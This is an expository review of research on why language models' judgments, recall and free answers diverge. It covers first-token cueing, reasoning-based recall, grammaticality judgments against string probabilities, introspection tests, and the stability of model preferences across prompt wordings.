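The first token of the answer is a smaller hint than a whole passage. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok and colleagues placed the first token of the right answer at the start of the model's response and let the model continue with greedy decoding, a method they call *first-token cueing*. They tested 16 open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 270 million to 72 billion parameters, on three sets of English quiz and search questions. They left out questions with single-token answers, because the cue would be the whole answer.

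The cue corrected between 22% and 49% of errors, depending on the model. In all but the three weakest models, the share was above 40% and did not fall as model size increased. It was 46.3% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 46.7% for the 70-billion-parameter one. The cue also turned some right answers into wrong ones, including about 4–6% of the right answers from these two models.

The decoding view explains some of the corrected errors equally well, because the right first token may already have had a fair probability. To separate these errors from the rest, Sok and colleagues collected the model's most probable first tokens, up to a combined probability of 95%, as candidates. They continued each candidate greedily and checked whether any resulting answer was right. The table divides the two Llama models' errors by whether the candidates included the right start.

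| Model | Right start among the candidates | Errors | Cue corrects | Some candidate leads to a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion | Yes | 2,004 | 54.0% | 63.0% |
| Llama, 8 billion | No | 2,624 | 40.4% | 24.8% |
| Llama, 70 billion | Yes | 1,265 | 49.6% | 57.9% |
| Llama, 70 billion | No | 1,793 | 44.6% | 22.6% |

In about two-fifths of the errors, the right start was among the candidates, so choosing a better first token might have been enough. In the other three-fifths, the right start was not among the candidates, and the cue corrected far more errors than even a perfect choice among them would have. These corrected errors make up about a quarter of all errors in each model (23% and 26%).

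A first token outside the candidates can still have a probability of up to 5%, so plain sampling would occasionally produce it. But the right first token often ranked far down the list. Averaged over the 16 models, it ranked below 50th in 41% of the errors and below 1,000th in 14%. The cue still corrected 30% of the errors in the lowest-ranked group, compared with 66% when the right token ranked second to fifth.

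### Whether the cue gives the answer away

The first token of an answer gives information about the rest. Someone who knows nothing about the 1900 Olympics could still guess "Paris" on hearing that the host city starts with P. If the model produces the answer from the first token in the same way, the corrected errors don't show that it stored the answer.

Sok and colleagues tried plausible but wrong first tokens, which lowered accuracy by 7 to 15 points. This does little to answer the objection, because a wrong start usually leads to a wrong answer whether the model is recalling or guessing. Comparing cues that reveal more or less gives better evidence. If the cue worked only by narrowing the options, it should help most when just one answer in the dataset begins with that token. For starts outside the candidates, these unique cues beat a perfect choice among the candidates by about 8 percentage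 points. Cues shared by 2 to 20 answers beat it by 10 to 16 points, although they can't identify the answer on their own. The advantage nearly vanished for cues shared by more than 20 answers. However, these counts cover only answers in the same dataset, so they imperfectly measure how much a cue reveals to the model.

The most direct test is the *crossed-cue control*. Sok and colleagues paired questions that call for the same type of answer, such as two questions about places. For both questions, the first token of the right answer was not among the candidates. They ran each question once with the first token of its own right answer and once with the first token of its partner's. For example, a question about an Olympic host city might get the first token of "Paris" in one run and of "London" in the other. The main comparison uses cases where the model had given both tokens a similar probability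 beforehand, so a model that is only guessing should treat them alike.

The four models in this test dropped their original answers about as often after the right start as after the wrong one. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model, for example, did so for 74% of the questions after the right start and 78% after the wrong one. But all four models tended to be more confident in what they wrote after the right start, as measured by how concentrated the token probabilities were. Their confidence was higher after the right start for 60–67% of the questions, where guessing would give 50%. If a model recognised the right start on some questions and was at chance on the rest, it would have recognised the start on 20–33% of them. The cue therefore does more than give the answer away, but the control suggests that guessing plays a large part in its success.

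Step-by-step reasoning can test whether the answer is stored without using a cue. Sok and colleagues had the two Llama models reason this way and drew 16 samples per question. For the smaller model, at least one sample was right on 77% of the questions where the cue had corrected an error, compared with 59% of all the questions it had got wrong. For the larger model, the figures were 62% and 47%. The cue and the reasoning thus tend to recover the same facts, as expected if the models stored them, though questions that are easy to guess would also produce some overlap.

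A model can do well on the crossed-cue control without showing a judgment–generation gap, because it may recognise the right start to an answer and still favour its own wrong one. In one experiment, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model started an answer with each of the 26 letters and 10 digits, then chose the complete answer to which it gave the highest probability. This raised accuracy from 50.0% to 52.2%, less than beam search achieved (53.0%), although at least one of the 36 answers was right for 64.2% of the questions. Where greedy decoding had begun with the wrong character, the model was more confident after the right character than after a typical alternative in 82.7% of cases, but more confident than after its own wrong character in only 39.9%.

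### Why reasoning changes the distribution

A model that reasons first often gives an answer that it would almost never give directly. One could see this as better sampling from the same distribution, but the probabilities of the answers themselves have changed. A direct answer a depends only on the question q, whereas an answer after reasoning also depends on the reasoning text r, so its overall probability is an average over those texts:

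P(a | q, with reasoning) = Σ P(r | q) × P(a | q, r), summed over all reasoning texts r.

Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.001 when the model answers directly. When the model reasons first, 60% of its reasoning texts mention a related fact that raises the probability to 0.7, and the other 40% leave it at 0.001. On average, a single answer after reasoning is right about 42% of the time, while ten direct answers have only about a 1% chance of including the right one.

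The dispute concerns the model's distribution over answers to the plain question, and the right answer can be almost absent from that distribution even if the model reaches it by reasoning. Because the model generates the reasoning too, the answer was in one sense always there in its distribution over longer texts, but that is true of every answer a model reaches.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, tested this on models whose reasoning can be switched on and off, so the stored knowledge is the same in both conditions. They drew up to 100 samples per question from Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B on two sets of 1,000 factual questions, most of which need no multi-step reasoning. If reasoning only picked out answers that were already fairly probable, direct answering should catch up as the number of samples grows, because an answer with a probability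 of 5% almost always appears within 100 samples. Instead, the gap in pass@k persisted up to 100 samples and often widened. Reasoning nearly doubled the score in some cases.

The researchers also replaced the reasoning of Gemini-2.5-Flash with the phrase "Let me think." repeated until it was as long as the original reasoning. This raised the accuracy of a single sample from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. Writing the phrase once helped less. The filler contains no clue to the answer and offers no alternative lines of reasoning to sample from, so better sampling can't explain the gain. The likely reason is that the model performs computation for every token it processes, and can use the extra computation to retrieve the answer. On the first set, the benefit declined beyond about 2,000 tokens of filler.

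Recalled facts helped more than filler. The researchers extracted the facts from the model's reasoning, removed any statement that gave the answer, and gave the rest back to the model with reasoning switched off. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model first answered "Jitari Malla". It correctly named Birendra when given its own list of earlier kings, but named the seventh king when given filler of the same length. Across the questions, such lists of facts recovered most of the gain in pass@k from reasoning.

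Calderon and colleagues considered a more sceptical explanation, that thinking only makes the samples more varied. A model that gives the same wrong answer in eight out of eight samples might get two right if its answers varied more. It would then be more likely to give at least one right answer, but it would not be right nearly every time. In the Gemini and GPT-5 models, thinking raised both the number of questions with at least one right sample and the number with almost all samples right. A higher temperature tends to raise the first number and lower the second, and a lower temperature does the reverse. An increase in both means that the right answer itself has become more probable.

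The result does not hold for three Gemma 3 models that had no special training in thinking and were only prompted to reason step by step. They found the right answer at least once on more questions but gave it consistently on fewer, which is what greater variety would produce. The evidence against the sceptical explanation therefore comes from models trained to think.

Even for those models, thinking might help because the model infers the answer from other facts instead of recalling it. Thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that the models had encoded but not recalled, and less than 20% of those they had not encoded. Calderon and colleagues take this difference as a sign of recall, since none of the facts requires several steps of reasoning. They acknowledge that it doesn't rule out inference, because a model that has not stored a fact may also lack the related facts needed to infer it.

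In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), Ma and Hewitt found that reasoning models do not, by default, reason as well as they could about factual questions. They also found that reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers, can teach the models to recall more of what they store.

Reasoning can also make a wrong answer more probable. On the first set of questions in *Thinking to Recall*, the final answer was right 41.4% of the time when every checked fact in the reasoning was true, and 26.4% of the time when at least one was false. On the second set, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Part of the difference arises because hard questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared samples for the same question.

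## The view that judging and generating draw on different knowledge

When a model judges a sentence or an answer, it does not look up the probability that it would have written that text, so the two need not agree. On this view, they can differ even when decoding works correctly, because the model learned to judge and to write from different material. It might learn to write "the keys are" from millions of ordinary sentences, and learn to answer questions about verb agreement from textbooks and language forums.

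On the recall view, a model has a single store of facts that a judging prompt makes easier to reach, so it should judge at least as well as it generates. If judging and generating draw on different knowledge, either can be better, and both can be accurate and still disagree. Most of the evidence comes from grammar, where researchers compare a model's verdict on a sentence with its string probability, the probability the model assigns to the whole sentence.

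### A dispute about grammar

Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, asked two versions of GPT-3 and an early ChatGPT whether each of 80 sentences was grammatically correct. Half of the sentences were ungrammatical, and they asked each question ten times. The models were right 57% of the time and tended strongly to reply "yes". None beat chance on the ungrammatical sentences, while human volunteers did far better on them. Taking each model's most common reply to a sentence made accuracy on the ungrammatical ones even lower, so random sampling did not explain the errors. Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models had not learned the rules of grammar.

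Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, replied that a model can follow a rule without being able to answer questions about it. They tested models on minimal pairs, sentences that differ only in the feature under test, and checked which sentence the model assigned a higher probability. The GPT-3 models were at or near ceiling on every construction except clauses nested inside one another, where people also scored below chance. When asked for judgments with the exact prompt from the human experiment, the same GPT-3 models scored near chance, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 beat the human participants.

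The GPT-3 models favoured the right sentence but failed to judge it correctly, the reverse of the Jefferson example. Recall failure probably doesn't explain this, because the judging prompt contained the entire sentence.

In their *Reply to Hu et al* (2024), Leivada, Günther and Dentella objected that people had judged single sentences while the models had the easier task of ranking pairs. The best single cutoff in string probability they could find sorted only 58–60% of sentences correctly into grammatical and ungrammatical. They also pointed out that the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scores counted "I will be meeting with John and Karen C" as a correct reply because it ended in the letter for "correct".

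*What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) argues that a sentence's probability depends on its message as well as its grammar, which explains why a single cutoff fails. A short sentence with a common mistake can easily be more probable than a long, correct one about something unusual. Only a closely matched pair holds the message constant. The objection shows that a string's probability is not a judgment of its grammaticality, but it doesn't undermine the result on matched pairs.

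### What a judging question demands

A year before that exchange, Hu and Levy (2023) compared the two methods on six models in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*. One method is to give a model the words "The keys to the cabinet" and read off the probabilities of "is" and "are". The other is to quote the same words in a question and ask which word is most likely to come next. A model that answered the question perfectly would give each word the same probability with either method.

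None of the six did. Direct probabilities nearly always gave the best accuracy, and their correlation with the prompted answers tended to weaken as the task moved from predicting a word to comparing whole sentences. Hu and Levy suggest treating string probabilities as a model's competence and its prompted answers as its performance, the terms linguists use for what speakers know and what they manage to do on a given occasion.

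Hu and Levy discuss an objection from the linguist Roni Katzir, who argues that the distinction between competence and performance doesn't apply to language models. A tired person may recover from a mistake given more time, but a model's parameters and the text so far fix its probabilities. Extra time changes nothing, so in his view the model's errors are errors of competence. Hu and Levy answer that worked examples in the prompt, or reasoning that the model writes out first, can correct such errors.

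This account is an alternative to the idea of separate knowledge. It assumes that a model has one body of knowledge, which shows in its string probabilities but only partly in its answers when it is asked to judge. If that is right, the difference between the two measures should shrink as models get better at handling questions.

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested whether the demands of a task hide what smaller models can do, using 13 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The idea of task demands comes from developmental psychology, where a child may have an ability but fail a test of it because the question is confusing. Models did better when scored by the probabilities they assigned than when asked to judge, and this advantage shrank with model size for both word prediction and grammar. It also shrank during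 the training of a single model, OLMo 7B. On grammar, however, the trend was nearly flat in two of the model families, whose verdicts stayed close to chance at every size.

Hu and Frank also found that models did worse when they had to write an answer to a reasoning problem than when the researchers ranked given answers by log-probability. They attribute this difference to something closer to decoding. Both methods use the same distribution, whereas asking a model to judge an answer changes the distribution.

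### Accurate both ways, but on different sentences

If task demands were the whole explanation, a model that answers judging questions well should give verdicts that match its own probabilities. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, checked this on 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, using 1,048 minimal pairs. For a pair of sentences S₁ and S₂, their Direct measure is the difference in log-probability:

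ΔDirect = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂).

The Meta measure comes from a judging prompt. In a forced choice, the model sees both sentences and replies "1" or "2". Because models may lean towards one position, the researchers put S₁ first in prompt p₁ and second in prompt p₂, and averaged:

ΔMeta = ½ × [log P("1" | p₁) − log P("2" | p₁) + log P("2" | p₂) − log P("1" | p₂)].

Both measures are positive when the model favours S₁. Some of the eight judging prompts showed one sentence at a time. Most of the eight asked which sentence was better or whether a sentence was acceptable, but one asked the model which sentence it was more likely to produce "as a large language model".

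All the models beat chance with both measures, and most were highly accurate. Yet agreement between the measures, expressed as Cohen's kappa, was only about 0.25. Kappa corrects for the agreement that two accurate methods would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

With a kappa of 0.25, the measures can therefore agree on far more than a quarter of the pairs. Suppose each is right on 90% of them. They would agree on 82% if their errors were unrelated, and on 86.5% if kappa were 0.25. The table shows how the pairs would divide in this example.

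| | Judgment right | Judgment wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Probabilities favour the right sentence** | 83.25% | 6.75% |
| **Probabilities favour the wrong sentence** | 6.75% | 3.25% |

When such a model favours the wrong sentence, it would still judge the pair correctly in about two-thirds of cases. This gap between judgment and generation involves no decoding. The opposite case, where the model favours the right sentence but misjudges the pair, is just as common.

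Probabilities were more accurate than judging prompts for models below 70 billion parameters, but less accurate for larger models. This partly fits the account based on task demands, but if verdicts were only an imperfect report of the probabilities, it is hard to see how they could become more accurate than the probabilities themselves.

The kappa of 0.25 is less conclusive than it looks, because two noisy measurements of the same knowledge also disagree, especially on pairs where the model has only a slight preference. Song and colleagues don't report the agreement between two differently worded judging prompts, which is needed to judge how low 0.25 is. If that agreement were also around 0.3, most of the disagreement could be noise.

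### Whether the verdicts reflect the model's own probabilities

Song and colleagues also tested for introspection, by which they mean that a model's verdicts carry information about its own probabilities that is not available elsewhere. A correlation between a model's verdicts and its probabilities is not enough to show this, because two models that have both learned English tend to favour the same sentences, so one model's verdicts will also predict the other's probabilities.

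A model's verdicts should fit its own probabilities better than another model's even if it has no special access to them, because a model resembles itself more than it resembles any other. Testing for special access therefore requires a comparison with a near-identical model. The OLMo family provides one, because its developers trained several versions on the same data in different random orders. If a model had special access to its own probabilities, its verdicts should match them better than they match those of another such version.

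The OLMo models' verdicts correlated about as strongly with other OLMo models' probabilities as with their own. On the 294 pairs that most divided the 21 models tested, the average correlation was 0.134 with a model's own probabilities and 0.145 with those of the other OLMo models. On all the pairs, the figures were 0.363 and 0.362. A comparison of all 21 models, adjusted for how similar the models were to each other, also found that a model's verdicts matched its own probabilities no better than those of other models.

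The result was the same when the task was to choose between two possible last words for a text. The texts included news and Wikipedia sentences, nonsense, and random strings of words. Nonsense is a useful test because it has no right answer that could make verdicts and probabilities agree.

This null result is weak evidence that no difference exists, because a real difference could be too small to detect. Suppose a model's verdicts have a correlation of 0.15 with its own probabilities, and those probabilities have a correlation of 0.9 with a sibling model's. If nothing else connects the verdicts to the sibling, their correlation with the sibling's probabilities would be 0.15 × 0.9, or 0.135. The difference between the two correlations would be only 0.015, which is very hard to detect. Using a more similar sibling makes the comparison fairer but also makes the expected difference smaller.

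The siblings also had only 7 or 13 billion parameters, a size at which models still do better with probabilities than with judging prompts. There were no such siblings to compare above 70 billion parameters, although looser comparisons again found no advantage. Song and colleagues acknowledge that larger, closed models might behave differently. The low correlation between a model's verdicts and its own probabilities supports their conclusion better than the lack of an advantage over a sibling does, because verdicts that simply reflected the probabilities would correlate highly with them whether or not a sibling matched the model.

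Other studies disagree on whether models have such access. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own answers help predict its behaviour better than explanations from other models that gave the same answers, even stronger models. But the other models all came from different families, so the advantage could reflect similarity rather than access. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) found that models asked whether they had written a text at a high or low temperature did no better than another model guessing from the same text. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) takes a middle position, arguing that models predict themselves best because their predictions and behaviour draw on the same learned concepts, but that this need not involve inspecting their own processing.

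### When judging is more accurate

Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, found a much larger advantage for judging prompts. Pasternak tested 17 instruction-tuned models, with 0.6 to 35 billion parameters, on 282 sentence pairs that differ only in which word is stressed. For example, one can answer "Who did Phil give a book to?" with "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" but not with "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator". Pasternak marked the stress in eight ways, including capitals, bold and italics.

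String probabilities beat chance in every model. In smaller models they also beat judging prompts, as in earlier work. But in three of the Gemma 4 models and one Qwen3.5 model, a forced choice was significantly more accurate than the probabilities. The largest Gemma 4 model reached 95.3%, the best result in the study.

Pasternak's explanation is that models rarely put a word in bold or capitals without a reason in the prompt. Both sentences in a pair are therefore unlikely outputs, which makes comparing their probabilities less reliable. In a forced choice, both sentences are in the input, so the model can compare them side by side, and it doesn't matter that it would seldom write them.

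This predicts that more unusual ways of marking stress will reduce the accuracy of probabilities more than that of judgments. When Pasternak replaced the capitals and bold with random strings of punctuation around the stressed word, accuracy fell for most models and methods, but more for probabilities than for forced choices. Forced choices significantly beat probabilities in twelve combinations of model and prompt, up from five.

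Another of Pasternak's results fits less well. When the models were shown one sentence at a time and asked whether it was acceptable, their accuracy was poor with ordinary markers and close to chance with the random ones, even though the sentence was in the input. Being able to compare the two sentences may therefore matter more than having them in the input, though Pasternak notes that a better prompt might have improved accuracy.

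These findings weaken the case for treating string probabilities as the true measure of what a model knows, but they can be explained without separate knowledge for judging and generating. A model could use the same knowledge of where stress belongs for both, and its string probabilities would still also reflect its writing habits, including a reluctance to use bold.

### Separate readouts or separate knowledge

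Song and colleagues infer from their results that the knowledge behind a model's judgments may differ from the knowledge behind the sentences it generates. But they measured a difference between two ways of getting information out of the model. These can disagree even when they draw on the same knowledge, if each adds its own errors or mixes in other information.

If judging and generating do draw on different knowledge, Pasternak prefers to compare them to comprehension and production in people. A language model has to interpret input and generate output, and there is no reason to assume that it uses exactly the same knowledge for both. Prompts that ask for a judgment would then measure comprehension, string probabilities would measure production, and neither would be the true test of the other. Pasternak also considers that a model's verdicts might rest on facts about language, much as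 someone can know a bread recipe without being able to bake. In that case, the verdicts would reveal little about the model's command of the language.

This comparison is loose. Computing the probability of a sentence also involves interpreting it, since the probability of each word depends on the words before it. Comprehension and production in this sense share most of the computation, so how much knowledge they share remains open.

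*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) offers some evidence from models' internal activations. Wang, Qiu and colleagues trained a probe to tell ordinary sentences from scrambled ones in six base models. On standard grammar tests, the probe separated good sentences from bad ones better than string probability did. It did worse at telling plausible sentences from implausible ones, which suggests it had picked up grammar in particular. Its scores correlated only weakly to moderately with string probability (0.09 to 0.47).

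The same activations nevertheless contain both kinds of information. Wang, Qiu and colleagues could also recover much of the variation in string probability (51–68%, depending on the model) from the activations at the last token of a sentence. Giving the probe the string probability as an extra input did not consistently improve its performance. This looks more like one set of internal states from which both kinds of information can be read than like two separate stores.

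Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, tried to separate grammar from probability more strictly. They trained their probes on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, so a probe relying on probability would have learned to treat improbable sentences as grammatical. Across 25 models, average accuracy fell by at most 3.2 percentage points compared with training on ordinary sentences. In nearly all models, the probe was also better at detecting some grammatical errors, while string probability was better at detecting others. If one were just a noisier version of the other, it should do worse on all of them.

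Even so, a model may contain a clear grammar signal that its verdicts don't reflect. A more direct test would weaken that signal and measure both string probabilities and verdicts. If both got worse, judging and generating would share at least that part of the model's knowledge. If only the verdicts got worse, the case for separate knowledge would be much stronger.

It is also uncertain how far results about grammar apply to facts. Gekhman and colleagues found that P(True) ranked factual answers better than the probability of writing them did, which is consistent with both this view and recall failure. Judging by elimination is the clearest case for different knowledge. Asked who wrote an opera first performed in 1650, a model could reject a composer born in 1900 on the date alone. Given a list of three such composers and the right one, it would endorse the right answer without having stored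 who wrote the opera. More sampling or prompting for recall would not reliably produce the name.

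## The view that the model has no preferred answer

On this view, a model has no answer until a prompt produces one, whereas the other three views assume that it already has an answer, or one for judging and another for writing. Before the prompt, the model has only a probability distribution over ways to continue a text. A plain question and a judging prompt begin two different texts, so their continuations need not agree.

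Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A human player thinks of an object and then answers yes-or-no questions about it. A chatbot told to do the same generates each reply to fit the earlier ones without settling on an object, and when the guesser gives up, it names one that fits them all. If the guesser regenerates that last message, the chatbot sometimes names a different object that fits just as well, which could not happen if it had chosen one at the start. With greedy decoding, it would name the same object every time, which would hide the fact that it had not chosen one. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026), which turns the game into a classroom exercise, compares it to a version described by the physicist John Wheeler, in which the players secretly agree not to choose an object and just keep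 their replies consistent.

Shanahan and colleagues apply the same idea to the character that a chatbot plays. They describe the model as holding a distribution, or "superposition", over the many speakers who could have produced the conversation so far. This account could explain why a model's judgments are often more accurate than its free answers. Many kinds of people, well informed or not, might reply to a plain question about the third president, but a list of lettered options looks like an exam with an answer key, which makes a well-informed speaker more likely.

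The account fits some models better than others. Shanahan and colleagues wrote about base models, and further training makes one character, the helpful assistant, much more likely. They also point out that a chatbot could commit to an object by recording it in text hidden from the guesser. Reasoning models could do this in their reasoning.

### Answers that change with the wording

If a model has no preferred answer, small changes to a question should change its reply. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, tested this with the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire of 62 statements with four options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and no neutral option. When they listed the options without insisting on a choice, even the most compliant of ten models gave no valid answer about a quarter of the time, and three of the four GPT models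 never gave a valid answer.

They then insisted that the models choose an answer, and asked about each statement in ten wordings with the same meaning. Mistral 7B gave contradictory answers on 14 of the 62 statements and GPT-3.5 on 23. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". The temperature was zero, so random sampling did not cause these changes.

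Asking for free text, such as a blog post, changed the answers again. On 19 statements for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral, the model agreed under most multiple-choice prompts but disagreed under most free-text prompts. No statement showed the opposite pattern. This one-way shift looks more like a habit tied to the format, such as agreeing with statements in a questionnaire, than a new opinion created by each prompt, which would be expected to produce changes in both directions. Such a habit could hide a stable opinion. Both models also gave consistent multiple-choice answers on most statements. Röttger and colleagues place them somewhere between a superposition of speakers and one stable character.

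Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found similar instability in five later models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They reversed the order of the options in 180 questions from international opinion surveys, or asked for the text of an option instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted the answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in human answers to the same questions.

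Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) ran a test closer to the judgment–generation gap in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. They asked a model to write an example or a non-example of a concept, such as a slant rhyme, and then asked it in a separate query whether the text was an example. Their incoherence score is twice the share of mismatches, so 0 means perfect agreement and 1 means agreement at chance level. Across nine models and 32 concepts, the score averaged 0.22, or a mismatch in 11% of cases. It ranged from 0.03 for o3-mini to 0.64 for GPT-4o.

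Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that the models contain conflicting representations of the same idea. But a model with one stable idea of a rhyme would also score as incoherent if it often failed to write one. In the paper's opening example, GPT-4o explains a rhyme scheme correctly, writes lines that don't follow it, and then recognises that they don't rhyme. Its explanation and judgment agree, and only the writing fails. The low incoherence score of o3-mini also shows that a language model can avoid most of this problem.

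### Stable rankings from forced choices

The best evidence for stable preferences comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They gave 23 models pairs of outcomes drawn from a set of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which the model preferred. They listed each pair in both orders and repeated each prompt, usually ten times at temperature 1. They then fitted a utility to every outcome, which is a number for how much the model favours it. In their formula, outcome x has an average utility μₓ and a variance σₓ², and the probability of choosing x over y is

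P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)).

The cumulative normal distribution function Φ equals one half when the average utilities are equal and rises towards 1 as the gap in favour of x grows.

These utilities predicted choices that Mazeika and colleagues had kept out of the fit, and did so better for larger models. Larger models also produced fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%. GPT-4o's utilities also stayed similar across seven languages and changes in phrasing and option labels. This stability is compatible with the instability in the survey studies, because a ranking of 500 outcomes can stay much the same while choices between outcomes ranked close together flip.

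The result holds for later models too. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities over countries, religions, animals and policies for seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every combination of model and topic.

Free answers followed the rankings less closely. Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire, and checked whether it named the option that its own choices ranked highest in utility. The largest models did so just over 60% of the time. Their other answers show a judgment–generation gap in models with coherent choices.

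### Indifference and hidden weak preferences

A model that shows no clear preference between two options may value them equally, may slightly favour one, or may have no attitude to them that stays the same when the question is reworded. These cases are easy to confuse because many models favour an option for its position or the letter that labels it.

In an example from Mazeika and colleagues, GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, and answered "A" whichever option was listed first. When they raised the sum to $10,000 it always took the money, and when they lowered it to $1,000 it always took the car. Its choices follow the value of the options, so answering "A" in both orders does not mean that the model has no attitude to them. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this pattern as the model's way of expressing indifference in a format that doesn't allow a tie, and they average over both orders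 to count it as a 50–50 result.

However, the same averaging can hide a weak preference. Suppose the model favours x by an amount d and favours whatever comes first by an amount b, and the two add up before a logistic function turns them into a probability:

P(x when listed first) = 1 / (1 + e^−(d + b)),  P(x when listed second) = 1 / (1 + e^−(d − b)).

With d = 0.5 and b = 4, the model chooses x 98.9% of the time when x comes first and 2.9% when it comes second. The average is 50.9%, which looks like indifference. Without the position effect, the model would choose x 62% of the time. Averaging the log-odds of the two probabilities (4.5 and −3.5) recovers d = 0.5, but this requires reading the probabilities directly, because almost every sampled reply is "A".

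Mazeika and colleagues support their reading by showing that averaging over both orders of the options makes the utilities fit better. But removing a position effect would improve the fit whether the model was indifferent or had a weak preference, so the better fit doesn't show which was true.

Khan and colleagues challenged the result that GPT-4o values lives in some countries above lives in others. They asked it to compare lives in every pair of 11 countries, with and without a neutral option. GPT-4o chose "no preference" in every comparison that offered it, but its answers produced a ranking of countries when the option was removed. They concluded that the question format largely creates the preference.

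Indifference alone would not explain that ranking. The researchers asked about each pair in both directions, so a habit of favouring one position should have cancelled out. It fits better to suppose that the model has a weak preference but has also learned a rule that all lives count equally, which it follows whenever the format allows. It would then consistently answer that the lives are equal when it can, and lean slightly towards one option when it has to choose.

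### Two explanations of a 70% result

Suppose a model has to choose between A and B in many separate conversations and picks A 70% of the time. It might have one stable preference with some noise. Under the standard logistic model of choice, a utility gap g in favour of A gives

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−g),

and a gap of about 0.85 gives 70%. Alternatively, the model might have no preference of its own and play one of two speakers, one who always prefers A and appears in 70% of conversations, and one who always prefers B and appears in 30%.

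Repeating the question cannot show whether the model has a preferred answer that it gives noisily or only a probability of giving each answer, because both views predict independent draws with the same probabilities. The fit of the logistic formula cannot show this either. The softmax has the same form, so any pair of token probabilities corresponds to some utility gap, whatever produced them. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out this shared form and treats token probabilities as noisy choices by a decision-maker with utilities.

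Other questions can distinguish the two explanations. The table adds an option C. For the noisy chooser, C is as far below B as B is below A. The speaker who prefers A ranks the options A, B, C, and the other speaker ranks them C, B, A.

| Test | One preference with noise | 70/30 mixture of speakers |
|---|---|---|
| A chosen over B | 70% | 70% |
| A chosen over C | 85% | 70% |
| A chosen over B after a small improvement to A | 79% | 70% |
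| Same choice twice in one conversation | 58% | 100% |

For the noisy chooser, the gap between A and C is 1.7, so it chooses A over C 85% of the time. Improving A by 0.5 raises the gap between A and B from 0.85 to 1.35, which raises the probability of choosing A over B from 70% to 79%. The speakers have firm preferences, so a small improvement doesn't change their choices. Two independent noisy choices between A and B agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%, while a speaker who stays in place for the whole conversation chooses the same option both times.

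In the last test, the first reply is already part of the text when the model answers the second time, and the model may repeat it for that reason alone. To check this, researchers could insert a first reply that the model did not write. If the model repeats inserted replies as readily as its own, the consistency comes from the conversation, much as earlier replies in a game of twenty questions limit what the object can be.

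Mixtures can also produce patterns that a single ranking cannot. If three equally common speakers have the rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, the model chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each time with a probability of two-thirds. But mixtures have limits too. Any speaker who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C, so

P(A over C) ≥ P(A over B) + P(B over C) − 1.

If a model picks A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time, any mixture of fixed rankings would have it pick A over C at least 80% of the time. A lower rate rules out all such mixtures.

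Economists face the same problem with people. In a preference reversal, people choose one bet over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected, which resembles a judgment–generation gap. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) finds that nearly all the published data on such reversals are compatible with stable preferences and symmetric noise. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) points out that, in general, researchers cannot use random choices to test a theory of preference without assuming something about the randomness. Different answers from two methods are therefore not enough to show that a model has no preferred answer.

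### Tests on later models

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) compared a single noisy ranking with a mixture of rankings. Seven open models made pairwise choices about the funnier of two jokes, the person a runaway car should hit, the larger of two US cities, and the isotope with the longer half-life. A single ranking with the same kind of noise for every item failed in nearly all cases, and inconsistencies remained when the researchers held the wording and option order fixed. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman over the athlete.

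This only partly contradicts *Utility Engineering*. Chawla and colleagues used a stricter test than counting cycles. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, but A beats C only 60% of the time, their test counts a violation even though there is no cycle. The formula in *Utility Engineering* allows such a result because each outcome has its own variance, but it does not allow a true cycle like the one in GPT-OSS.

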